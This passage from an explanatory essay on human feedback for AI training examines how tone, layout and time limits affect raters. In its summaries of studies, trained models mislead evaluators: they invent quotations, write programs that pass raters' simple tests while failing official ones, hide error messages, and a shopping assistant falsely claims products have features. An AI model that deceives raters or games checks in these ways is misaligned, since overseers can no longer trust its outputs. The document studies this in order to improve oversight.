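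The percentages appear to cover sound reasoning as well as flawed, because participants reported 39% of the missing steps and more than 66% of the contradictions and inventions, and those three rates can't average below 51%. So a confident tone may have made people less likely to report errors, whether or not there were any. That could still do harm in a labelling task, but it's different from becoming worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The drop was largest for missing steps, which people also found hardest to spot.

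These participants weren't short of time. Each judged one picture and one explanation, and the median session lasted 6.8 minutes. Detection rates stayed about the same when the researchers excluded fast responses. This suggests that tone can influence people who aren't in a hurry, although the fastest participants may have been quick readers rather than hurried ones. The result may not carry over to drug interactions, which people can check in a leaflet, unlike moral judgments.

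Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, got a different result about strong confidence. Their 304 participants rated how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI answer that was hedged, neutral or highly confident. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after highly confident ones. Neutral answers also roughly doubled the odds of changing sides compared with hedged ones, while highly confident answers had no clear effect.

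Answers with more facts, statistics and citations also persuaded people more, so people could use invented evidence to the same effect. The AI's answers on the factual claims were always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a confident tone makes people more likely to accept a false claim. But neutral answers were the most persuasive, followed by highly confident and then hedged ones, which matches the order of the reward model's scores in Zhou and colleagues' study. Across these experiments, hedging repeatedly made answers somewhat less influential, while it is doubtful that adding "undoubtedly" to a plain statement makes it more persuasive.

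Hedging can also improve people's judgment. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants read exchanges in which a worker followed a helper's instructions to place puzzle pieces, and judged whether the latest move was right.

| What participants saw | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A generic message | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| A message that described the move | 67.3 | 57.1% |
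| A hedged message | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| The puzzle board itself | 53.7 | 30.1% |

With hedged messages, people accepted fewer than half as many wrong moves as with generic ones, and did nearly as well as those who could see the board. The difference between their ratings of correct and wrong moves also grew, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of everything. The benefit was smaller in another group, whose messages were hedged only when a measure of uncertainty passed a set threshold. They accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and didn't become clearly better at telling correct moves from wrong ones.

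Raters may prefer answers without hedges even when hedges help them catch mistakes. A participant who rated hedged messages 56 and generic ones 78 would choose the generic message in a side-by-side comparison, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn to favor answers without hedges.

People can learn how much to trust a confident tone if they find out when confident answers were wrong. In a 50-round trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, players chose each round whether to rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up, then learned the result. When the agent's confidence always matched its accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time. When it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, players relied on wrong confident answers 73% of the time. In later rounds, after the agent had become reliable, these players made the right decision only 86% of the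 time, compared with 98% for players whose agent had started out too hesitant.

The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study did not have this kind of feedback, because nobody had established which answers were wrong before the raters marked them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that controlled studies establish the effect of single cues, while real conversations combine many. The polished grapefruit answer has a confident tone, a table and a bold summary, and none of these experiments measured what happens when all the cues favour the same wrong answer.

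## Wrong answers that pass a timed check

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers probably looked up very little, but even a rater who looks things up can accept a wrong answer. With only a few minutes, people tend to rely on the same few checks, such as searching for the main claim or running a program on an easy input. These checks catch the errors people usually look for, so training a system on the resulting labels can remove those errors and leave the others in place.

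### How training gets past a partial check

Suppose a rater of health answers always looks up the drug named in the opening summary but never checks the table further down. An untrained system gives 100 wrong answers. In 60 of them the summary and the table contain the same mistake, and in the other 40 only the table is wrong. The rater rejects the 60 and accepts the 40.

Training on these labels rewards answers whose summary holds up when the rater checks it with a search. Suppose training makes 30 of the 60 rejected answers fully correct and fixes only the summary in the other 30. The system then gives 70 wrong answers, down from 100, but the rater accepts all of them, up from 40%.

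Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out a general case in which raters see only part of what a system did. They assume that a rater guesses the rest and values the result accordingly:

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here $o$ is what the rater saw, $s$ is one possible account of what really happened, $B(s \mid o)$ is how likely the rater thinks that account is, and $G(s)$ is what the result would be worth if that account were true. Training increases $G_{\text{obs}}$, whatever the result is really worth.

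Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that installs software and can hide error messages. In an illustration with invented figures, a working installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and a rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked. A failure then scores 0.8 if the message is hidden and −1 if it is visible, so training favours hiding it. Lang and colleagues show that the gap closes if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that, but they call this case unrealistic.

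### Counting the wrong answers that raters accept

To score raters, researchers need a *gold label* for each item, meaning the answer they treat as correct. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers:

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
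| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The false positive rate is 12 out of 40 wrong answers, or 30%. It is easy to confuse with the error rate, which counts both kinds of mistake (12 + 9 out of 100, or 21%), and with the share of accepted answers that are wrong (12 out of 63, or 19%).

A higher false positive rate can just mean that the rater has become more lenient. If this rater accepted 58 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, the false positive rate would rise to 50%, but the error rate would rise only from 21% to 22%. When both rates rise substantially, the rater has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

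### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured these rates on two tasks for the same models before and after training.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages, from a dataset called QuALITY, averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The gold labels came from three to five people who answered each question without a time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

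The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues started from Llama 2 for questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programs, and trained them on example answers. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. Those people had no time limit.
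- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward came from a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts on the same program. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

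For the question task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept the 35 who did well enough on ten practice items. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. For the programming task, the researchers kept 10 of 20 students, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator saw the same problem twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

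Evaluators were paid more for being right, which raters who give preference labels usually are not. A question earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For programs, the payment also depended on stated confidence:

| Verdict on a program | Payment |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100% confident | $9 |
| Correct, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | $1 |

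A student with no idea whether an answer was correct would earn $5 on average by calling it right or wrong with full confidence, and $2 by admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" responses, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. They counted a verdict as approval if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that the output was correct.

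### False positives rose while correctness barely changed

| Set-up | False positive rate | Error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The evaluators hadn't just become more lenient, because their error rates rose too. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

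The false positive rates cover only problems that both versions of a model got wrong, so the two versions are compared on the same questions. The sampling left about 100 such problems per set-up, too few for precise figures but enough to make an 18-point rise unlikely to be chance. The error rate went up for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten students who checked programs. The result for programs only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.049$).

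The evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard after training. On questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds each after training, compared with 540 before, and their tests were slightly more numerous and varied.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness to test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On questions, this training rewarded only the right choice of answer, not the quality of the arguments. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing, so many chose "unsure".

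### What misled the evaluators

The models invented quotations both before and after training, but evaluators found the later ones more convincing. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Before training, the model supported the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. After training, it supported the same answer with what looked like a quotation from the passage, full of figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. The evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

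Other arguments used real quotes that didn't support the answer, so they were harder to catch, even for evaluators who compared them with the passage. The trained models' arguments were also more consistent. An untrained model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed.

The case of the programs is closest to that of the invented rater who checks only the summary. In one example, a trained model's program passed all four tests that a student wrote, and the student was 100% sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. If the student's tests had been a random sample of the official ones, the program would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of passing all four. People write simple tests, and training had rewarded the model for writing programs that pass them.

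Students also looked for code that was likely to crash on unusual inputs. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and a student spotted this at once. The trained model's program avoided that mistake and passed five of the student's tests, but was still wrong.

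Wrong programs from the trained model also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which were the easiest check for such programs to pass.

### A problem in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code that cast doubt on the question-answering results.

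Neither reward model was given the passage when it scored an argument, so neither could check whether the argument was true. The task-specific model wasn't given the passages during training either. The model that wrote the arguments received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as insufficient. In most cases, the model writing the arguments could only guess an answer and make the guess sound good.

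Re-running the original code with the general reward raised the reward and slightly lowered accuracy, as in the original paper. But the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The replication then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

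The missing passages were not the only cause of the falling accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues withheld them again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't test which of the two changes made the difference, partly because each run took eight specialised processors about three days.

The human evaluation was not repeated, so the false positive rate for the corrected model is unknown. A more accurate model can still give wrong answers that are harder to spot. If 28% of the corrected model's answers were wrong and evaluators accepted 70.2% of those, about 20 answers in 100 would be wrong and accepted, compared with about 22 for the original untrained model, which had about 48% wrong and 46.7% of those accepted.

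The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about ordinary training.

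Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design and that they never prompted or directly rewarded the models for misleading people. They said that popular training software commonly shortens long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full passages. They left the passage out of the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document.

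The critics answer that the paper mentions none of this. An appendix lists what each model received and shows no passage for the reward models. But it also shows none for the model writing the arguments, which did get the start of each passage, so a reader couldn't have worked out what happened. In the earlier experiments that the reply cites as precedents, judges also had help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the text. A commenter on the original forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that other researchers had cited the paper as a case of training going wrong naturally, when it was closer to a deliberate demonstration.

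The question-answering figures are therefore best read as measuring what happens when the reward depends only on how plausible an argument is. The people who provide ordinary preference labels could usually have looked something up, even if many didn't.

### Other models and other checkers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran a similar test at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. A large model wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems. It earned a reward when a smaller model accepted a correct solution in the helpful role, or a wrong one in the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the smaller model to catch the latest wrong solutions.

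People with limited time then judged the solutions. Over the rounds of training, they became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones, although the training used no human judgments. People also missed errors that a small model had missed. The researchers rewarded deception on purpose, so the result shows that training can hide errors from hurried people but doesn't show that ordinary training will.

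In a part of the experiment that involved no deception, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check in the time they had. So a developer with perfect gold labels could still end up with answers that raters struggle to judge.

In another study, the user couldn't have caught the error even with unlimited time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The user wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. When the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training for user satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers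 estimated that the model's internal sense of what was true hadn't deteriorated much, but its claims no longer followed it.

Experts describe something similar in newer and much stronger models, though they didn't measure how often they were fooled. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a set of research-level physics problems, expert feedback notes that weak models tend to make visible errors in the first steps. The best models' wrong solutions tend to be well formatted and plausible, with the error buried in the algebra or in an assumption. Poor layout can also make correct work look wrong. The same feedback describes GPT-5's solutions as consistently correct but poorly formatted, often as bullet points with unfinished sentences.

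Readers can't detect some errors from the answer alone. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts who hadn't been told what to look for had particular trouble spotting the system's technical failures, because they had to compare its answer with the documents.

People miss many errors even when their job is to find them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the verdicts of an AI judge that scores teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the verdicts. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct verdicts. Their average agreement score was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct verdicts, so some experts probably had doubts that weren't strong enough to count as disagreement. They also rarely changed their own ratings.

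### Was the time limit to blame?

The time limit alone can't explain the rise in false positives, because evaluators had the same limit before and after training. It could still have contributed if the errors left after training took longer to find. To test that, a second group would have to judge the same outputs with no limit. If that group accepted far fewer of the trained models' wrong answers, time would be part of the cause. Wen and colleagues had no such group. The people who set the gold labels had no time limit, but they answered the questions themselves and never judged the models' arguments.

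On the question task, three minutes was too short to read the whole passage. At about three words to every four tokens, a passage has around 3,750 words and takes nearly 16 minutes to read, so an evaluator who only read would get through less than a fifth of it. Checking whether a quotation appears in the passage takes much less time. An evaluator who did this would have caught the invented quotations, but not the real ones chosen to mislead.

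The task-specific reward came from the judgments of people with no time limit, and the general one from Arena votes. Wen and colleagues note that such voters often spend only about a minute. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and 23.5 points with the general one. This is weak evidence that haste among the people who supply training labels makes little difference, because neither reward model could see the passage. Neither could therefore reward an argument for being true, however carefully people had judged the originals.

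Withholding the passage from a reward model is a poor way to simulate a hurried rater. Someone with three minutes can read part of the text and look up a suspicious quotation. A reward model without the passage is like a rater who has no access to the text, and more time wouldn't help that rater.

The students judging programs had more time, and they used an average of about 9.3 of their ten minutes on the trained model's programs. Some would probably have used more than ten if allowed. But the extra tests they wrote for those programs didn't help them. More time would help if students spent it working through the code or thinking of unusual inputs, but much less if they spent it writing a sixth simple test.

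## Does lack of time cause reliance on surface cues?

Raters often work to short deadlines, and they often favour answers that are long, well laid out or confident. It is natural to blame the deadlines. Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey of problems with RLHF attributes some errors in human feedback to "limited time, attention, or care". If time is the main problem, a company could get better labels by paying for more of its raters' time. That conclusion rests on four premises:

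1. Many time allowances are too short to check a long answer.
2. Raters who can't check fall back on surface cues.
3. Those cues often favour the wrong answer.
4. Given more time, raters would check, and would be able to.

The first three claims could all be true even if more time would not help. A rater might have too little time to check the answers, choose the wrong one because of its layout, and still make the same choice with an extra hour.

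### Three raters who choose the same answer

Suppose three people choose the polished grapefruit answer, with its mistake about simvastatin. The hurried rater wanted to look the drug up but ran out of time. The effort-saving rater had 20 minutes but earned the same for a guess as for a careful check. The stuck rater had plenty of time and tried hard, but didn't know enough pharmacology to spot the error or had no reliable source to consult. All three give the same preference label, but they would respond differently to changes in their working conditions.

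| Rater | A longer allowance | A bonus for accuracy | The drug's leaflet beside the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Checks more | Changes little, since the timer still runs out | Checks faster |
| Effort-saving | Finishes just as early | Checks more, if the bonus is large enough | Checks a little more, since it takes less effort |
| Stuck | Takes longer and makes the same choice | Tries harder and makes the same choice | Gets it right if evidence was all they lacked |

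How large the bonus has to be depends on what the check costs the rater. If checking takes $t$ hours, the rater could earn $w$ an hour on other items, and the check raises the chance of a correct choice by $\Delta p$, then a bonus $B$ makes it worthwhile when

$$B \times \Delta p > w \times t$$

A rater who earns $15 an hour gives up $1.25 by spending five minutes looking up simvastatin. If the search raises the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 95%, the bonus for a correct choice has to be more than $2.27 to make the search worthwhile. Employers can pay such a bonus only on items where they already know the right answer.

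It is hard to tell from labels alone whether a rater lacks skill or isn't really trying. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) models online workers who could give wrong answers for either reason. By the arithmetic that Cai and Li used for attentiveness, a worker who always tries and is right 60% of the time gets the same score as one who tries on only a quarter of items, is right on 90% of those, and guesses the rest.

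Venanzi and colleagues used the time raters spent on each item to help separate the two. Their model estimates a plausible range of times for each item and treats answers outside it as probably not genuine attempts. On datasets of real crowdsourced labels, the method was up to 11% more accurate than the alternatives they tested. It would probably miss a rater who reads both grapefruit answers at an ordinary pace and then picks the one with the table.

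### Are allowances too short?

By the time formula, a full check of the grapefruit pair takes about 54 minutes. Google's raters reported having between 3 and 30 minutes per task, which is too little for a full check. But a rater who notices that the answers disagree about simvastatin can settle that point in about five minutes, so many of those time limits are long enough for the most important check.

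A short time limit does not always constrain raters, either. Wen and colleagues' evaluators used all three minutes they had per question, so the limit may well have constrained them, but the lawyers who used about two of their 20 minutes were not short of time.

### Do rushed raters turn to surface cues?

According to psychologists who study decisions under time pressure, people typically start by working faster. If that isn't enough, they leave out some of the information, and under heavier pressure they switch to a simpler way of deciding. For example, someone choosing a flat might weigh the rent against the commute when they have plenty of time, but compare only the rents when they are in a hurry.

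Simpler methods can be the better choice when time is short. In 1988, Payne, Bettman and Johnson simulated several decision strategies on a computer and found that, under time limits, some shortcuts were clearly more accurate than the full procedure of weighing all the information. Suppose you are choosing between four flats and have time to study only two in detail. You could compare the rents of all four in that time, whereas studying the flats one by one would leave two unconsidered. In the simulation, no single shortcut did well in every situation. In the experiments that followed, people adapted their strategies to the time pressure and the options, in much the same ways that had worked well in the simulation.

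So time pressure makes people use less information, but the information they keep isn't necessarily a surface cue. A hurried rater could take the good shortcut of ignoring the layout, finding where the two answers disagree and searching for that one fact. But headings and length are visible at a glance, while finding a disagreement takes attentive reading, so looking for disagreements is probably the first thing hurried raters give up.

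The social psychologist Shelly Chaiken distinguished heuristic processing, in which people judge by simple cues, from systematic processing, in which they weigh the content itself. In her account, systematic processing requires both ability and motivation. Lack of time reduces ability, but the effort-saving rater lacks motivation, and the stuck rater lacks ability for a reason other than time.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) provides the best direct evidence about hurried raters and length. Online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long story, usually science fiction. Freelance writers had prepared a short argument for each answer, supported by quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose the answer they had argued for, and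 a larger one if that answer was wrong.

For every ten extra words in an argument, workers chose its answer 1.2 percentage points more often, compared with workers who saw only the story. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not indicate which answer was right. The effect of length was small, though, because arguments could have at most 500 characters, or about 80 words. Even the largest possible difference in length would shift choices by less than ten points.

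Parrish and colleagues had no group that judged the arguments without a time limit, so their result doesn't show that the 90-second limit caused the preference for longer arguments. Other studies suggest that people rely on surface cues even without a deadline. PRISM participants favoured longer answers even though the median answer took 14 seconds to read, and Park and colleagues' participants reported fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning although nobody was rushing them. Time pressure may increase this reliance, but it isn't the only cause.

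### Do the cues favour the wrong answer?

Surface cues can mislead raters, but how often they do depends on where the answers come from. A confident tone was a poor guide to correctness in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers told the models how to sound, but a fair one in Zhou and colleagues' test, where the models received no such instructions. In the second case, a hurried rater who picks the confident answer will do better than chance. Lack of time is most harmful when a cue consistently favours the wrong answer, because collecting more labels can't correct an error that most raters share.

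### Could raters do better with much more time?

For *QuALITY*, the dataset that Wen and colleagues used for their question task, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) asked people to answer the same four-option questions about long passages, either with or without a time limit. In the timed version, workers could study the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 45 seconds to choose, with the passage on screen for the first 40. The instructions encouraged them to skim and use the search function. In the untimed version, workers read a whole passage and answered all 20 questions about it, which took roughly 50 to 60 minutes.

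Workers answered 48.2% of questions correctly in the timed version, where guessing would give 25%. In the untimed version, 91.2% of individual answers matched the gold label. That figure is a little inflated because these workers helped set the gold labels. But when people who hadn't worked on the passages answered the questions, the majority answer of three was correct 93.5% of the time.

This wasn't a controlled comparison of time limits. The question writers earned a bonus for questions that most timed workers got wrong and untimed workers got right, and the untimed workers earned larger bonuses for correct answers. But a 43-point difference is too large for these incentives alone to explain. People who have the evidence in front of them, the skill to read it and a reason to be accurate can do far better with an hour than with 45 seconds.

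Timed workers also improved with practice. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, still with 45 seconds per question, probably because they found better ways to search the text. They got 83.8% of the attention checks right. The researchers had written these easier questions so that a quick search would usually find the answer. Whether 45 seconds is enough therefore depends on the question.

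### Doubling a short limit changed little

Before their main experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a smaller group of workers. Some workers had complained that 60 seconds wasn't enough to read the arguments, but raising the limit to 90 improved accuracy only very slightly. At 120 seconds, accuracy was if anything a little lower than at 90. Workers who saw only the story, without quotations or arguments, gained the most from longer limits.

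In the main experiment, most workers didn't use their full 90 seconds. The median time was 69 seconds for workers who saw only the story and 57 for those who also had the quotations and arguments. Workers who spent longer on average weren't more accurate.

Two minutes may still be far too short. A 5,000-word story takes about 21 minutes to read, so a typical reader would get through 5% of it in one minute and 10% in two. Parrish and colleagues accept that 120 seconds may have been too little, but say they would then have expected larger differences between workers. This reply isn't very strong, because even someone who reads 300 words a minute gets through only 12% of the story in two minutes.

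The QuALITY results make the objection more persuasive. Accuracy on two-option questions isn't directly comparable with accuracy on four-option ones, because guessing works better with two. If people either know an answer or guess at random among $m$ options, the share they know is

$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

where $p$ is the share they get right.

| Time with the text | Options | Correct | Known, after allowing for guesses |
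|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds (Pang and colleagues) | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| 90 seconds, story only (Parrish and colleagues) | 2 | About 67% | About 34% |
| No limit (Pang and colleagues) | 4 | 91.2% | 88% |

The figures are rough, partly because Parrish and colleagues chose especially tempting wrong answers, but they suggest that going from 45 to 90 seconds barely helps, while going from 90 seconds to an hour helps a great deal. An experiment that compares only short limits can fail to show the benefit of a long one.

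Finishing early also doesn't prove that workers had enough time. Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, which they estimated came to $16.40 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time. At that rate, 30 more seconds cost a worker about 14 cents, so the extra time paid off only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 34 percentage points. Workers who doubted that another half-minute of skimming would help that much had good reason to submit.

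Giving workers relevant text helped more than extending the time limit did. On the largest group of questions, accuracy rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% when workers also saw the writers' quotations, although half the quotations supported the wrong answer. Median time also fell from 69 seconds to 54. Adding the written arguments brought no further improvement.

### Can a time limit improve judgments?

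*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that limiting the time for each judgment improved quality. Online workers in the United States and India judged how relevant documents were to a search topic, and the study compared their judgments with those of trained assessors. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives detailed results from the same experiments. The table shows agreement with the assessors after combining several workers' judgments of each document, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

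| Rule | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Document disappears after 15 seconds, earlier answers allowed | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Document disappears after 30 seconds, earlier answers allowed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Document stays for exactly 30 seconds, no earlier answers | 0.61 | 0.50 |

An upper limit by itself made little difference on this measure. The clear improvement was among US workers who had to look at every document for exactly 30 seconds. Without a limit, half of the US judgments took less than 13 seconds and three quarters took less than about 27, so the 30-second rule made most of these workers spend more time than they would have chosen. The benefit may have come largely from stopping people from rushing, which would help raters who were saving effort but not those who were short of time.

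Some of the improvement is probably also due to chance. The researchers tested ten fixed durations from 6 to 50 seconds, and agreement for US workers ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 without a smooth pattern, peaking at 30 seconds. Workers were least reliable on the two most technical topics, eye damage from ultraviolet light and carbon monoxide poisoning.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) also found that time limits made people judge relevance faster with little effect on quality. However, a 30-second limit may be ample for judging relevance but too short for checking facts.

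The same caution applies to pictures, where people need even less time. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to see photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and name the breed. After the researchers merged two breeds that were hard to tell apart, accuracy was 88.3%, 97.8% and 96.0%, respectively. The point at which extra time stopped helping varied from one photograph to the next. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy was 68.8% at 0.1 seconds and 95.0% at one second.

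With only ten people in each group, the small drop at 2.5 seconds could be due to chance. Lim and colleagues suggest it could be boredom, and four of the ten people in that group said the wait was too long. They also cite a study by Walczyk and colleagues in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe time pressure. A slightly short limit may help people concentrate, but a much shorter one prevents them from doing the task.

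### Why slower raters aren't always more accurate

Venanzi and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how long workers took and how accurate they were. If lack of time caused errors, one might expect workers who took longer to make fewer of them. The workers had to decide whether a web address matched a name from a news article. Among the 13 items that had a correct match and more than ten judgments each, workers who took longer were clearly more accurate on three and clearly less accurate on two, and there was no clear relationship on the other eight.

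Each item had few judgments, so the individual results are uncertain, but chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one clear relationship among 13. The researchers think difficulty explains the pattern. "Switzerland" is easy to match at a glance, so a worker who takes a long time over it may be distracted or confused. "Southern Avenue" is ambiguous, so a worker has to open the page to be sure, and one who takes longer is doing that check.

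In other data, most people were slower when they were wrong. Lim and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which more than 2,500 people labelled small photographs with no time limit. Of the people in their comparison, 2,425 took longer on average over the pictures they got wrong, and 118 took longer over those they got right. Hard pictures probably made people both slow and inaccurate, so this doesn't show that thinking longer made their answers worse. For the same reason, the lack of a correlation in Parrish and colleagues' data doesn't show that time is useless.

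Time may also matter more for finding things than for judging them. In *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), workers watched short videos and ticked the activities they saw. Those who took longer found slightly more of the activities present (a correlation of 0.23), but their ticks were no more likely to be right (0.04). A rater checking a long answer has to find a false claim before judging it, so extra time could help in the same way. But the correlation is weak, and a study of videos is little evidence about texts.

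These results support only part of the last premise. The QuALITY results suggest that raters with enough time, skill and evidence can check much better. Whether they would do so if given more time is much less certain, because evidence from workers who choose their own pace suggests that many stop early.

### An experiment to test the claim

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary both the time limit and the surface cues while using the same long AI answers throughout. None of the experiments described so far did this. Hosking and colleagues varied tone, and Yang and colleagues varied length, but neither varied time. Parrish and colleagues varied time, but only up to two minutes and with short arguments written by people.

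The materials could be pairs like the grapefruit answers, each with a correct answer and one containing a planted error. The researchers would make two versions of the wrong answer with identical claims. One would have plain paragraphs and the other headings, a table and a confident tone. Raters would see one version or the other at random, and would get 3, 15 or 60 minutes, also at random. For each allowance $A$, the influence of the cues is

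$$C(A) = P(\text{wrong answer wins} \mid \text{polished}) - P(\text{wrong answer wins} \mid \text{plain})$$

If lack of time causes reliance on surface cues, $C(A)$ should shrink as the time allowance grows. Better accuracy alone wouldn't show this, as these invented results illustrate.

| Result | Allowance | Plain wrong answer wins | Polished wrong answer wins | Influence of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
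| Both cases | 3 minutes | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Time reduces reliance on cues | 60 minutes | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Time improves accuracy only | 60 minutes | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

In the last row, raters with an hour catch more errors, but polish misleads them as much as before. A company that saw only the better accuracy might wrongly conclude that surface cues no longer misled its raters.

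Software should record how long raters spend and what they look up, because a longer time limit can make a difference only if raters use the extra time. If $C(60)$ is no lower than $C(3)$ and most raters finish within five minutes, the time limit was probably not what held them back. Two more groups could then show what did, one earning a bonus for accuracy and the other with the relevant leaflet open beside the answers. If the bonus makes the biggest difference, most raters were saving effort, and if the leaflet does, most lacked evidence. To identify raters who lack the necessary skill, the planted errors should include some that a quick search would expose and some that only a specialist could recognise.

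This experiment would need about 780 judgments for each combination of time allowance and version, or about 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop in $C$ between 3 and 60 minutes. If every rater used the full time, the judgments would take more than 1,600 hours and cost about $25,000 at $15 an hour. Judgments from the same rater aren't independent, so the experiment would actually need more of them. Pairs half as long would take about 27 minutes to check in full and would cut the cost roughly in half, but surface cues may have less influence on short answers that raters can read easily.

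## Setting time allowances and making answers quicker to check

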